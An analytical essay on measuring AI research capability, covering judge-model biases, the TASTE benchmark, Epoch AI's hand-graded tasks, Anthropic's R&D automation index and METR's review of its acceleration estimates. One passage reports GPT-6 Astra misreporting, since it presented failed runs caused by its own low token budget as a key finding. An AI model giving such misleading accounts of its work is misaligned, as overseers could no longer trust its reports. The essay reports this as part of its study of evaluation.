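A judge's random errors pull every win rate toward 50% if they are equally common in both directions. A model that deserves to win 80% of comparisons then wins only 68% when the judge errs a fifth of the time. One source of random error is the order in which the judge sees the two outputs. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test of how well models judge AI safety research proposals, found that reversing the order could change a model's stated probability of preferring one proposal by up to 25 percentage points, and averaged the two orders. If a laboratory always showed the human's work first, the order effect would become a consistent bias for or against the model.

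A judge model's preference for its own output doesn't average out over many comparisons. When Epoch AI tested models on its own work in November, Hong found that they preferred their own output to better work by humans. A judge may also favor closely related models, which is a concern whenever a Claude model judges Claude against a person. Having another company's model judge the same comparisons would help estimate the size of this effect, though models from different companies may share some preferences. *TASTE* can't measure the effect because Claude Opus 4.6 wrote both proposals in every pair.

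A judge can also favor length, polish or some other feature that is easier to see than quality. In *TASTE*, the feature was how directly a proposal answered the question that prompted it. The models were told not to focus on this, but it seemed to drive 42% of their verdicts on proposals written for the same question, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points, although there were only 18 such pairs.

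A lab can check whether a judge prefers longer answers by comparing outputs of similar length. Suppose a model wins 70% of comparisons when its answer is much longer than the human's and 52% when the two are about equally long (invented figures). The 52% is probably a better guide to the quality of the content, although some longer answers may be longer because they contain more of value. Length could matter in Anthropic's next-step test unless Anthropic rewrote the human and model proposals in the same form. A researcher's next step may be a terse instruction typed in the middle of a session, whereas a model asked for a proposal will usually write something fuller.

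Hindsight is the other concern in that test. A related error is outcome bias, in which people rate a decision as worse because it happened to turn out badly. The problem is that knowing the outcome also gives the judge real information, but only about the researcher's step.

Suppose hindsight raises the model's win rate by 10 points at weak moments, where the researcher went wrong, and lowers it by 10 points at strong ones. Without hindsight, the model would win 54% of the weak moments instead of 64%, and 30% of the strong ones instead of 20%. If only one decision in ten is weak, the gain at strong moments would outweigh the loss at weak ones, and the model's overall rate would rise from 24% to 32%. The same bias can therefore make the headline rate too high and the reweighted estimate too low.

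Anthropic could measure the effect by having the judge redo its verdicts without access to the rest of the session. It could also resume a sample of sessions from the model's suggested step, which would cost more but would give the judge the outcome of both paths.

### Correcting for known error rates

Readers can correct a win rate if they know how often the judge is wrong in each direction. Sensitivity is the share of comparisons that the judge awards to the model when the model's output really is better. Specificity is the share it awards to the human when the human's is better. The observed rate combines the model's deserved wins with the ones it got by mistake:

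observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For an observed 64%, it gives:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 64% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 73% |
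| 0.9 | 0.7 | 57% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 90% |

The last three judges all have an average accuracy of 80%, but the corrected rates range from 57% to 90%. A reader therefore needs both error rates to correct a result, and a statement that a judge "agrees with experts 80% of the time" doesn't provide them.

The correction also widens the margin of error. With 129 comparisons, the 95% interval around 64% is about 8 points either way. Dividing that margin by 0.6, the denominator in the second row, widens it to about 14 points, so the interval around the corrected 73% runs from roughly 60% to 87%, even if the reader knows the error rates exactly. When sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge's verdict is unrelated to quality and no correction is possible.

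Anthropic hasn't published its judge's error rates, but the model's 20% win rate at strong moments limits how often the judge could have wrongly favored the model. A judge with a specificity of 0.7 would wrongly award the model 30% of the comparisons that the human deserved to win. If it was at least as likely to choose the model when the model was better, the model's overall win rate would be at least 30%. The judge's specificity at strong moments was therefore probably at least 0.8, or at least 0.73 if the true figure is at the top of the sampling interval.

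If the same limit held at weak moments, the model's true win rate there would be at least 55%, from the formula with a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.8. But the limit may not hold there, because hindsight about the researcher's failed step may bias the judge toward the model. The strong moments can't reveal that bias.

Random errors distort the two sets differently, as a correction applied to both of them shows:

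| Judge's accuracy in each direction | Weak moments | Strong moments | Overall, if 10% are weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 64% | 20% | 24% |
| 90% | 68% | 13% | 18% |
| 80% | 73% | 0% | 7% |

Random errors by the judge make the model look worse on the moments in the headline result but better over all decisions. A defender of the 64% could fairly argue that these errors had lowered it, but correcting for them would also mean lowering the overall estimate.

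### Checking the judge against people

A laboratory can estimate the error rates by giving people a small random sample of the same comparisons. The people should be experts in the work, and they shouldn't know which output came from the model or, in a case like the next-step test, how the session ended. Suppose a model judge has decided 2,000 comparisons, awarding 64% to the AI model, and experts review 200 of them:

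| | Judge prefers model | Judge prefers human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts prefer model | 100 | 12 | 112 |
| Experts prefer human | 28 | 60 | 88 |

If the experts are right, the judge's sensitivity is 100/112, or 89%, and its specificity is 60/88, or 68%. The formula turns the observed 64% into 56%.

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a more general way to combine many cheap verdicts with a few reliable ones. For a win rate, it takes the judge's average over all the comparisons and adds the average difference between experts and judge in the sample:

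estimate = judge's rate on everything + (experts' rate − judge's rate, both on the sample)

Here that is 64% + (56% − 64%) = 56%. The method doesn't require separate error rates, and it also works for scores out of ten, differences between two models and trends over time. The sample measures the judge's average error and the formula removes it, so the method doesn't depend on the judge being correct.

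How much the judge improves on the experts alone depends on its quality. With only the 200 expert verdicts, the 95% interval would be about 6.9 points either way. Adding the judge's 2,000 verdicts narrows it only to about 6.5 points, because the judge disagrees with the experts on a fifth of the cases. If it disagreed on only 5%, the interval would be about 3.7 points, and matching that with experts alone would take around 670 verdicts.

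Both methods need a fresh sample whenever the work being judged changes, including when it comes from a new model. The automated judge in the Remote Labor Index failed because its calibration on older models didn't carry over to newer ones. In the next-step test, Anthropic would also need separate samples from the weak and strong moments, since hindsight probably pushes the judge in opposite directions in the two cases.

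### Research proposals and expert agreement

The correction can be no more accurate than the experts' verdicts, and experts often disagree about research. To build *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues had Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety experiments in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

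Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't help, because afterward researchers who hadn't talked to each other agreed 49% of the time. Agreement reached 68% only for judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, which were 65 of the 353 comparisons between proposals for the same question.

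The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and no proposal appears in more than ten. For each pair, the correct answer is the preference of one researcher who was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate human accuracy at 77% by comparing these answers with scores from researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the one who set the answer. On the 50 pairs where another single researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

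The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, which is only weak evidence that it can do the task at all. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. If all 19 had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60% on average. Fable 5's score did rise from 48% to 60% as it was allowed more reasoning, which is some evidence of real ability. The other 18 models scored within the range that guessing could produce.

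Some of the models' errors may come from bias rather than a lack of ability. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs that combined proposals for different questions. If Baig and colleagues measured this the same way as the overall 60%, it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right. A judge that is wrong that consistently is following some rule the experts reject, perhaps the preference for proposals that answer the question directly. Labs may find such a rule easier to correct than a lack of judgment.

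*TASTE* is usable because it filters out the pairs of proposals over which researchers hesitated or saw little difference, but this also selects its tasks. Experts agree 77% of the time on the clear cases that remain, and about half the time across ordinary pairs. The finding that people judge proposals better than models therefore covers only the clearer cases. The other pairs have no agreed answer, so nobody can say how well people or models judge them.

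*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example of how such a filter can favor one side. Two equally good models each solve half of all tasks, but the test contains only tasks that the first solves and the second fails, so the first looks far better. The filter in *TASTE* is much milder, but it keeps pairs that one person felt sure about, and another person with similar training is more likely than a model to judge those pairs the same way. A filter based on a model's confidence would probably have narrowed the gap. Baig and colleagues had little choice but to use some filter, since they would otherwise have had almost no reliable answers to score against.

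Even the filtered answers contain errors. If two researchers make independent mistakes and agree 77% of the time, each is right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would then score about 87% on *TASTE*. Applying the error-rate correction to the answers, with sensitivity and specificity both set to 0.87, raises Fable 5's score from 60% to about 64%.

This doesn't show that the judge in Anthropic's next-step test was as poor as these models. Its job was easier because it was shown how each session turned out. A judge that was right only 60% of the time in each direction could never produce a win rate below 40%, so it couldn't have produced the 20% at strong moments. The results in *TASTE* are more relevant to a laboratory that uses a model to pick the best of several untried research plans.

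### Grading work by hand at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath Erdős, has tested models on its own staff's work. In its October round, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each task had a rubric listing the requirements Epoch AI would expect an employee's work to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

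Epoch AI would have rejected all of the outputs behind that 65% or sent them back for revision, so a judge who only accepts or rejects work would have reported zero instead of 65%. Hong and colleagues also warn that the models may have met the easier requirements. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

One failure shows why it helps to have a judge who knows the work. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget (the limit on how much they can write) so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. Somebody who read only the write-up might have credited it with an interesting result.

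The November round tested newer models, and Epoch AI again graded their work by hand. Hong reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. No model met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's standard when analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

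A reader who relied on the index would have thought the two leading models were interchangeable. The hand-graded test uses different tasks as well as a different judge, so the 17-point gap can't be attributed to the judge alone. The gap may also depend on only a few tasks. In a set of 11 tasks, scoring 100% instead of zero on one of them raises a model's average by 9 points.

Epoch AI also selects its tasks to some degree. In October it removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. If models had scored 100% on that task, including it with the other 11 would have raised the average only from 65% to 68%. But it would have changed the more striking finding, that the best models can't do any of the tasks to an employee's standard. If evaluators drop each task once a model has mastered it, models will always fail at the tasks that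 remain.

### Faults in human judges

Recordings of the discussions for *TASTE* show why experts disagree. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 6% both had found it confusing. More time or clearer writing could fix those. But 23% came from different expectations about how well a technique would work, and 21% from different views of how much importance, novelty and practicality should count. Adding judges averages out these differences but doesn't settle who is right. A result that depends on these judgments could change if a laboratory hired reviewers from another school of thought.

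The researchers also had only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and 60 minutes to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. A model that disagreed with these hurried judgments wasn't necessarily wrong. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that this was too little time for a considered opinion, and that the models were similarly limited because they used few tokens and couldn't search the web.

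Even so, the scoring and discussion took about 90 hours of researchers' time, roughly an hour for each of the 92 pairs in the benchmark. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid researchers in Anthropic's August experiment, that time would cost $13,500. A laboratory that publishes results every few weeks won't spend that much on every test, but it could pay experts to judge a random sample and use a model for the rest.

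Human judges may also have a stake in the answer. Epoch AI's staff were deciding whether a model could do their own jobs, which might make them strict. Employees of an AI company have a financial reason to be lenient toward its models, and may also want to believe their work is succeeding. Even outside reviewers may have strong opinions about AI. Hiding who produced the work can reduce these biases, and First Proof's referees did not know which system had written each proof. This is harder when a model has a recognizable style. A lab can test whether the blinding worked by asking reviewers to guess which output came from the model. If they guess correctly much more than half the time, their opinions of AI could still be affecting their verdicts.

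## Sampled work records and withheld evidence at Anthropic

Epoch AI could grade models by hand because it gave them only a few tasks. In September 2026, Anthropic tried to measure something much broader, the share of all its AI research and development that Claude leads. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports this share as an R&D automation index, along with figures on how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. The index starts from a sample of ordinary work, so it avoids the main weakness of the next-step test, in which Anthropic chose which moments to test.

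IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) ("Claude already leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI R&D"), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents. Anthropic sorted the tasks into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff and models carry out this work, and a separate Claude rated how automated it is.

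The ratings use a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely alone. At the levels between, AI assists, collaborates or leads. At AL4, AI can complete most tasks from a high-level prompt while people only supervise. In August, Claude led about 26% of the measured work, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and did none of it entirely alone.

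### Selection that sampling doesn't remove

Anthropic could sample only work that leaves a record. An agent logs everything it does, whereas two researchers who abandon an idea over lunch may write nothing down. The sample therefore probably overrepresents Claude's work. If a fifth of research work leaves no record and Claude leads none of it, the share Claude leads falls from 26% to 0.8 × 26% ≈ 21%.

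The index also depends on how much weight each category gets. Suppose Claude leads only the repair of failed jobs, which makes up half of a team's tasks but 15% of its working hours. Claude then leads 50% of the work if every task counts equally, and 15% if every hour does. One drawback of weighting by hours is that people spend fewer hours on a category as Claude takes it over. The fairest weight is probably the time the work would take without AI, though that has to be estimated.

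Grouping tasks can make progress look more sudden than it was. If each category gets a single level, a category counts as led by Claude only once Claude leads the typical task in it. Suppose Claude led 40% of the tasks in every category in February, and by August it led 60% in about a quarter of the categories and still 40% in the rest. The index would jump from zero to about 25%, although Claude's share of all tasks rose only from 40% to 45%.

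New work can raise the index too. Suppose Claude leads 10 of a team's 100 tasks, or 10%. If cheap agents make another 20 tasks worth doing, such as extra charts and checks, and Claude leads them all, its share rises to 30 out of 120, or 25%, even though people still lead every task they led before.

Claude rated its own contribution, and nearly two-thirds of the work was at the "collaborates" level, where a slightly lenient judge could promote it to "leads". If Claude really led 20% of the work, wrongly promoting one in 13 of the other tasks would produce 26%. A constant tendency to promote tasks can't explain the whole rise, because it would also have raised the index in February, when it was below 1%. But fewer tasks were probably near the dividing line in February, so the same judge would have had fewer chances to make this mistake.

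Even with these faults, the index is better evidence about ordinary research than a collection of striking examples. None of the faults is likely to turn a share near zero into 26%, unless the categories or the new work distort the index far more than seems plausible. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data and have them monitor such measures. The evaluators could check the sampling by asking random employees at random times what they were working on, which would also capture work that leaves no record.

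### What employees think AI adds

A share of work doesn't translate directly into speed, so Anthropic has also asked employees how much more they produce with AI. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview raised output about fourfold, according to gentic.news. Anthropic's system card for the model also put the productivity gain at about fourfold. Anthropic's June essay reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

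Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, objects in its post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that nobody outside the company knows what "4x" means. It could mean that AI helps as much as speeding up everything employees do four times, including thinking and meetings, which Redwood Research calls serial labor acceleration. It could also mean that the same week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, which is a much weaker claim.

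Suppose an engineer uses AI to do in 40 hours what would have taken 160 hours by hand. She could honestly report a fourfold gain. But if 100 of those 160 hours are for charts and small tools she would never have made by hand, AI replaced only 60 hours of work she would otherwise have done. By that measure the gain is 1.5-fold, plus whatever the extras are worth.

Redwood Research's own low-confidence guess for serial labor acceleration was about 1.55. To convert a figure like this into progress in AI, it uses a simple model in which faster staff help less than proportionally, because experiments also need computing power:

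speed of AI research = (labor speedup)^0.55 × (growth in computing for experiments)^0.45

It then assumes that about two-thirds of AI progress comes from research and one-third from larger training runs. With computing held fixed, a fourfold labor speedup makes research about 2.15 times as fast, and overall progress about 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 = 1.8 times as fast. A 1.55-fold labor speedup makes overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Redwood Research is unsure of the exponent and considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With those values, a fourfold labor speedup makes overall progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast.

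Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it observed, or around 40-fold. Redwood Research puts the requirement at about 5.3-fold. Anthropic's view of how close it was to its risk threshold therefore depended at least as much on how it converted productivity into overall progress as on the survey. Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish its reasoning or let an outsider review it.

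Employees may also misjudge their own gains. In METR's first trial, developers believed AI had saved them 20% of their time when it had slowed them down. Redwood Research still thinks a careful survey would be useful. It would prefer to ask employees who understand the different definitions and have thought about the question, even though they wouldn't be a representative sample. That seems right for an estimate that depends on understanding the question, provided the report says how the company chose the employees.

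Anthropic relied on another staff survey in its February risk report, where it argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found the survey too small, its answer options too coarse and its framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. In a survey of 20 people, that would move the result by five percentage points. METR agreed with the conclusion about risk only because of other evidence, and said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone.

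### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR later studied the pace of research inside Anthropic. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees worked there from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use the company's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

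METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main measurement behind this estimate is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on that scale 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9. This wider range is safer for readers to use, because the 95% interval assumes that one method of analysis is correct.

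Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make some of the apparent acceleration an artifact. It also suggests that Anthropic may instead tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so comparing only Anthropic's models may be the better guide.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without the added AI help would have been 1.2. The added help therefore made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). The full effect of AI would be somewhat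 larger, because the researchers were already using some AI in the earlier period.

Like most of the evidence so far, the result is limited largely to tasks with clear answers, because those make up most benchmarks. News reports can easily leave out this limit. AP (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, which sounds like a claim about every kind of ability. If abilities that are harder to score are improving more slowly, the overall rate is less than double.

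Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds METR's estimate consistent with what Anthropic and OpenAI have said about themselves. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the estimate rests largely on data Anthropic supplied. METR contributed an analysis by people who don't work for Anthropic and could see far more than other outsiders.

### A report with a reason to understate

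Alongside the assessment, METR published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. A lab may prefer its models to look weaker in this kind of document. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. According to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold in the version that took effect in July if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI automation is a plausible cause.

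In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic also lowered its confidence in that assessment because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning models scored too high for the tests to measure further improvement.

METR read a private version of the report, which was less reassuring than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative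 than "less than two".

The public statement was true, but it would have been just as true of a speedup of 1.2 as of 1.97. A reader who knew only that the speedup was significant and below two might have guessed 1.5. The company's own estimate was almost a third higher, so the reader would have needed to adjust the guess upward. An estimate just below two, with a realistic margin of error, also leaves a substantial chance that the true figure is above two, even if it is more likely to be below.

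METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of July 15. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project and didn't see the redacted evidence, concludes from the published assessment that Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

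Part of this disagreement may come from different baselines. Benzinga describes Anthropic's August claim as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI, whereas Cotra's summary of the threshold compares today's progress with a past rate. By the rough calculation above, AI's added help could make progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be while total progress ran at twice its old rate. A reader should check the baseline for each figure before deciding that two such figures conflict.

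In early November, Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The stronger language may reflect three more months of progress, but it also appeared in a document for investors, who have reasons to welcome fast progress and must be warned about risks. Comparing a company's statements to investors with its risk reports is one of the few checks on its incentives that outsiders can make, though the two documents need to cover the same date.

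### What METR couldn't publish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice about redactions. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

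METR's team saw the material that was redacted for the public and took it into account, so the redactions don't themselves bias the estimate of two, but they do prevent readers from checking it. Lorica notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. If Anthropic had unfavorable evidence there that METR never saw, the estimate could be biased without METR knowing.

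Publishing everything might not have settled the question either. METR describes much of the redacted evidence as ambiguous, and both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret it.

A report without redactions can still leave out a lot. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic requested no specific redactions that needed comment in the February risk report. That report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and the staff survey, none of which the public could see in full. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But if a company can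 veto reviews, readers see only the ones it allows, so they also need to know how many it has blocked.

### The unraveling argument

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of a well-known argument that silence should count heavily against whoever stays silent. Suppose a laboratory has scored its model's research ability from 1 to 5, and readers consider each score equally likely. The laboratory can reveal the score or say nothing, but it can't lie. It wants readers to believe the score is high.

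If every laboratory stayed silent, readers would guess the average, which is 3. A laboratory with a 4 or a 5 would do better by revealing its score. Once those laboratories do, silence can only mean a 1, 2 or 3, so readers lower their guess to 2. Now a laboratory with a 3 gains by revealing its score. Only the 1s and 2s are then still silent, so readers guess 1.5, and laboratories with a 2 reveal their scores too. In the end, readers treat silence as a 1, and every laboratory with a higher score has disclosed it without any law requiring disclosure.

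The argument assumes that readers know the laboratory has a score and whether it wants them to guess high or low. It also assumes that the laboratory can reveal the score without expense or other burden, and that readers can trust the score once they see it.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unraveling stops partway if readers can't tell whether the silent party has anything to reveal. Robert Verrecchia had found a similar result in 1983 for information that would harm the party revealing it, for example because competitors could use it. Both results apply here, since a laboratory may not have run a test, or may have run it but be unable to publish the result without giving away a trade secret.

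Suppose half of all laboratories can't reveal their scores, whatever the scores are. Out of ten laboratories, five are silent for this reason, and their average score is 3. The other five have scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The ones with a 1 and a 2 also stay silent, because outsiders can't distinguish them from the laboratories that can't reveal their scores. The seven silent laboratories then have an average score of (15 + 1 + 2) ÷ 7 ≈ 2.6. A laboratory with a 3 still prefers to reveal it, because 3 is above that average.

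| Laboratories that can't reveal their score | Others that stay silent | Best guess after silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | Those with a 1 | 1.0 |
| 10% | Those with a 1 | 1.7 |
| 50% | Those with a 1 or 2 | 2.6 |
| 90% | Those with a 1 or 2 | 2.9 |

Silence still lowers the estimate below 3 in every row, but only slightly when innocent reasons for it are common. This benefits laboratories with poor results, because readers can't distinguish them from those protecting real secrets.

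Trade secrets can lead the best laboratories to stay silent along with the worst. The table assumes that the need for secrecy is unrelated to the score, but a method that greatly speeds up research is what a laboratory would least want its rivals to see. Suppose laboratories with a 5 always keep quiet for this reason and all the others are free to choose. Laboratories with a 1 or a 2 will also keep quiet, and the average silent score will be (5 + 1 + 2) ÷ 3 = 2.7.

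### Applying it to Anthropic's redactions

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety. Some information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. These reasons are plausible, and the assessment concerned how Anthropic speeds up its research, which competitors would like to know. But a badly run lab could give the same reasons, so they shouldn't reassure readers much on their own.

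It is also unclear which way Anthropic would want to push readers, because in November 2026 it was both selling shares and close to its own risk threshold. If it wanted its research to look slower, the unraveling argument would reverse, and readers would infer a 5 from its silence instead of a 1. The redactions are therefore almost no evidence of whether the true acceleration is above or below two. Readers should keep METR's central estimate but rely on it less than on one that outsiders could reproduce.

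Missing evidence is a stronger reason for doubt when publishing it would reveal nothing of commercial value. A competitor would learn almost nothing about how to build a better model from seeing each of the nine models' win rates in the next-step test at moments where the researcher had chosen well. The same is true of the wording of a survey question or the number of people who answered it. Trade secrecy is a poor explanation for leaving out such details, but the laboratory may just not have thought of including them. It makes sense to ask for them before assuming the worst, and to apply a larger discount if the laboratory refuses without explanation.

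METR's table lists the evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so a reader can consider whether each withheld item sounds like a secret that rivals could use. Without the table, the reader would know only that something was missing. An evaluator who has seen the withheld material can also state, without revealing its content, whether publishing it would have weakened the conclusion.

### Samples chosen by an interested party

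A laboratory usually has many results and publishes the best, but the unraveling argument assumes it has only one fact to reveal. *Strategic Sample Selection* (2021), by Alfredo Di Tillio, Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen, compares the highest results from a larger set with the same number of results picked at random. It shows that the highest results can be more informative if the reader knows how large the original set was.

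Suppose a model's score on one run differs from its true ability by a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of ten runs is on average 4.6 points too high, but it varies less than a single score, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. A reader who knows there were ten runs can subtract 4.6 and get a more precise estimate than one random run would provide. The average of all ten runs would be better still, with an error of about 0.9 points.

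This advantage depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose most are small but a few are very large, perhaps because a model occasionally finds a leaked answer. If the errors follow an exponential distribution with the same standard deviation of 3 points, the best of ten has a standard deviation of 3.7. It is then less informative than a random run, because picking the best result mostly selects for large errors.

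A reader who doesn't know the number of runs loses the advantage in either case. If the published score could be from a single run or the best of ten, the uncertainty about whether to apply the 4.6-point correction is larger than the error in a single run. A laboratory that wants to publish its best result can therefore make it far more useful by also reporting the number of runs, which rarely reveals a secret.

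### Readers who give silence too much credit

All these corrections assume that readers allow for what they don't see. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), using a game much like the example above. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The second player then guessed the number. The second player earned more when the guess was closer, and the first earned more when it was higher.

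Players usually revealed high numbers but often stayed silent about low ones. Some kept hiding their numbers because many guessers weren't skeptical enough and guessed too high after silence. The informed players expected this on average, so hiding a low number made sense. If guessers always guess 3 after silence, players with a 1 or a 2 hide, and those guesses are 1.5 points too high on average.

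Jin, Luca and Martin found a related problem in a later experiment, *Complex Disclosure*. Informed players had to report the truth, but they could present it as a long string of numbers that the other player had to add up. They chose complicated reports more than half the time, and the other players systematically misinterpreted them. A system card of several hundred pages may be long because there is a lot to report, but readers can still miss an unfavorable result in it, much as they missed the 20% in the footnote to Anthropic's next-step test.

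In the first experiment, guessers became more skeptical when they learned the true number after each round. Readers of capability reports seldom get this feedback, because they usually never learn what a laboratory left out. The August risk report is an exception, since METR's review let readers compare "not yet by a factor of 2" with a private estimate just below two. A reader who had expected the public wording to conceal a weaker result would have adjusted in the wrong direction.

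## What a report must disclose to be reweighted

Readers can correct drug trial results for selection largely because the trial reports contain the numbers they need. CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), the main list of what such a report should include, dates from 1996 and is endorsed by hundreds of medical journals. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) opens with the statistician Douglas Altman's line that "readers should not have to infer what was probably done" and sets out the current version, a 30-item checklist and a flow diagram.

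CONSORT's flow diagram accounts for everyone assessed for the trial. Suppose investigators assess 1,000 people, exclude 400 who don't meet the entry criteria, randomize 600, lose track of 30 and analyze 570. A reader can use the 400 to judge how selective the trial was, and needs the 30 to calculate best and worst cases. The checklist also covers the entry criteria, who was blind to the treatment, the reasons for excluding anyone after randomization, and any outcomes or analyses added after the trial began. CONSORT sets standards for reporting a trial, not for running one, so the report of a badly designed trial can still comply fully.

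Registration fixes the plan in public before the results are in. An international committee of journal editors requires investigators to register a trial before enrolling anyone if they want its journals to consider it, according to *Clinical trial registration and reporting*, a survey of US academic organizations. US law allows 21 days after the first participant enrolls. Investigators must name their outcomes, with the measures and time points they will use, and post results on the website ClinicalTrials.gov within 12 months of collecting the last data on the main outcome. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that the law didn't apply to most of the more than 500,000 studies listed on the site by July 2024. The exempt studies include phase 1 trials, usually a drug's first tests in people.

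### Positive results before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 were registered beforehand, and 17 of them (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 later trials were registered before publication, and only two (8%) found a benefit.

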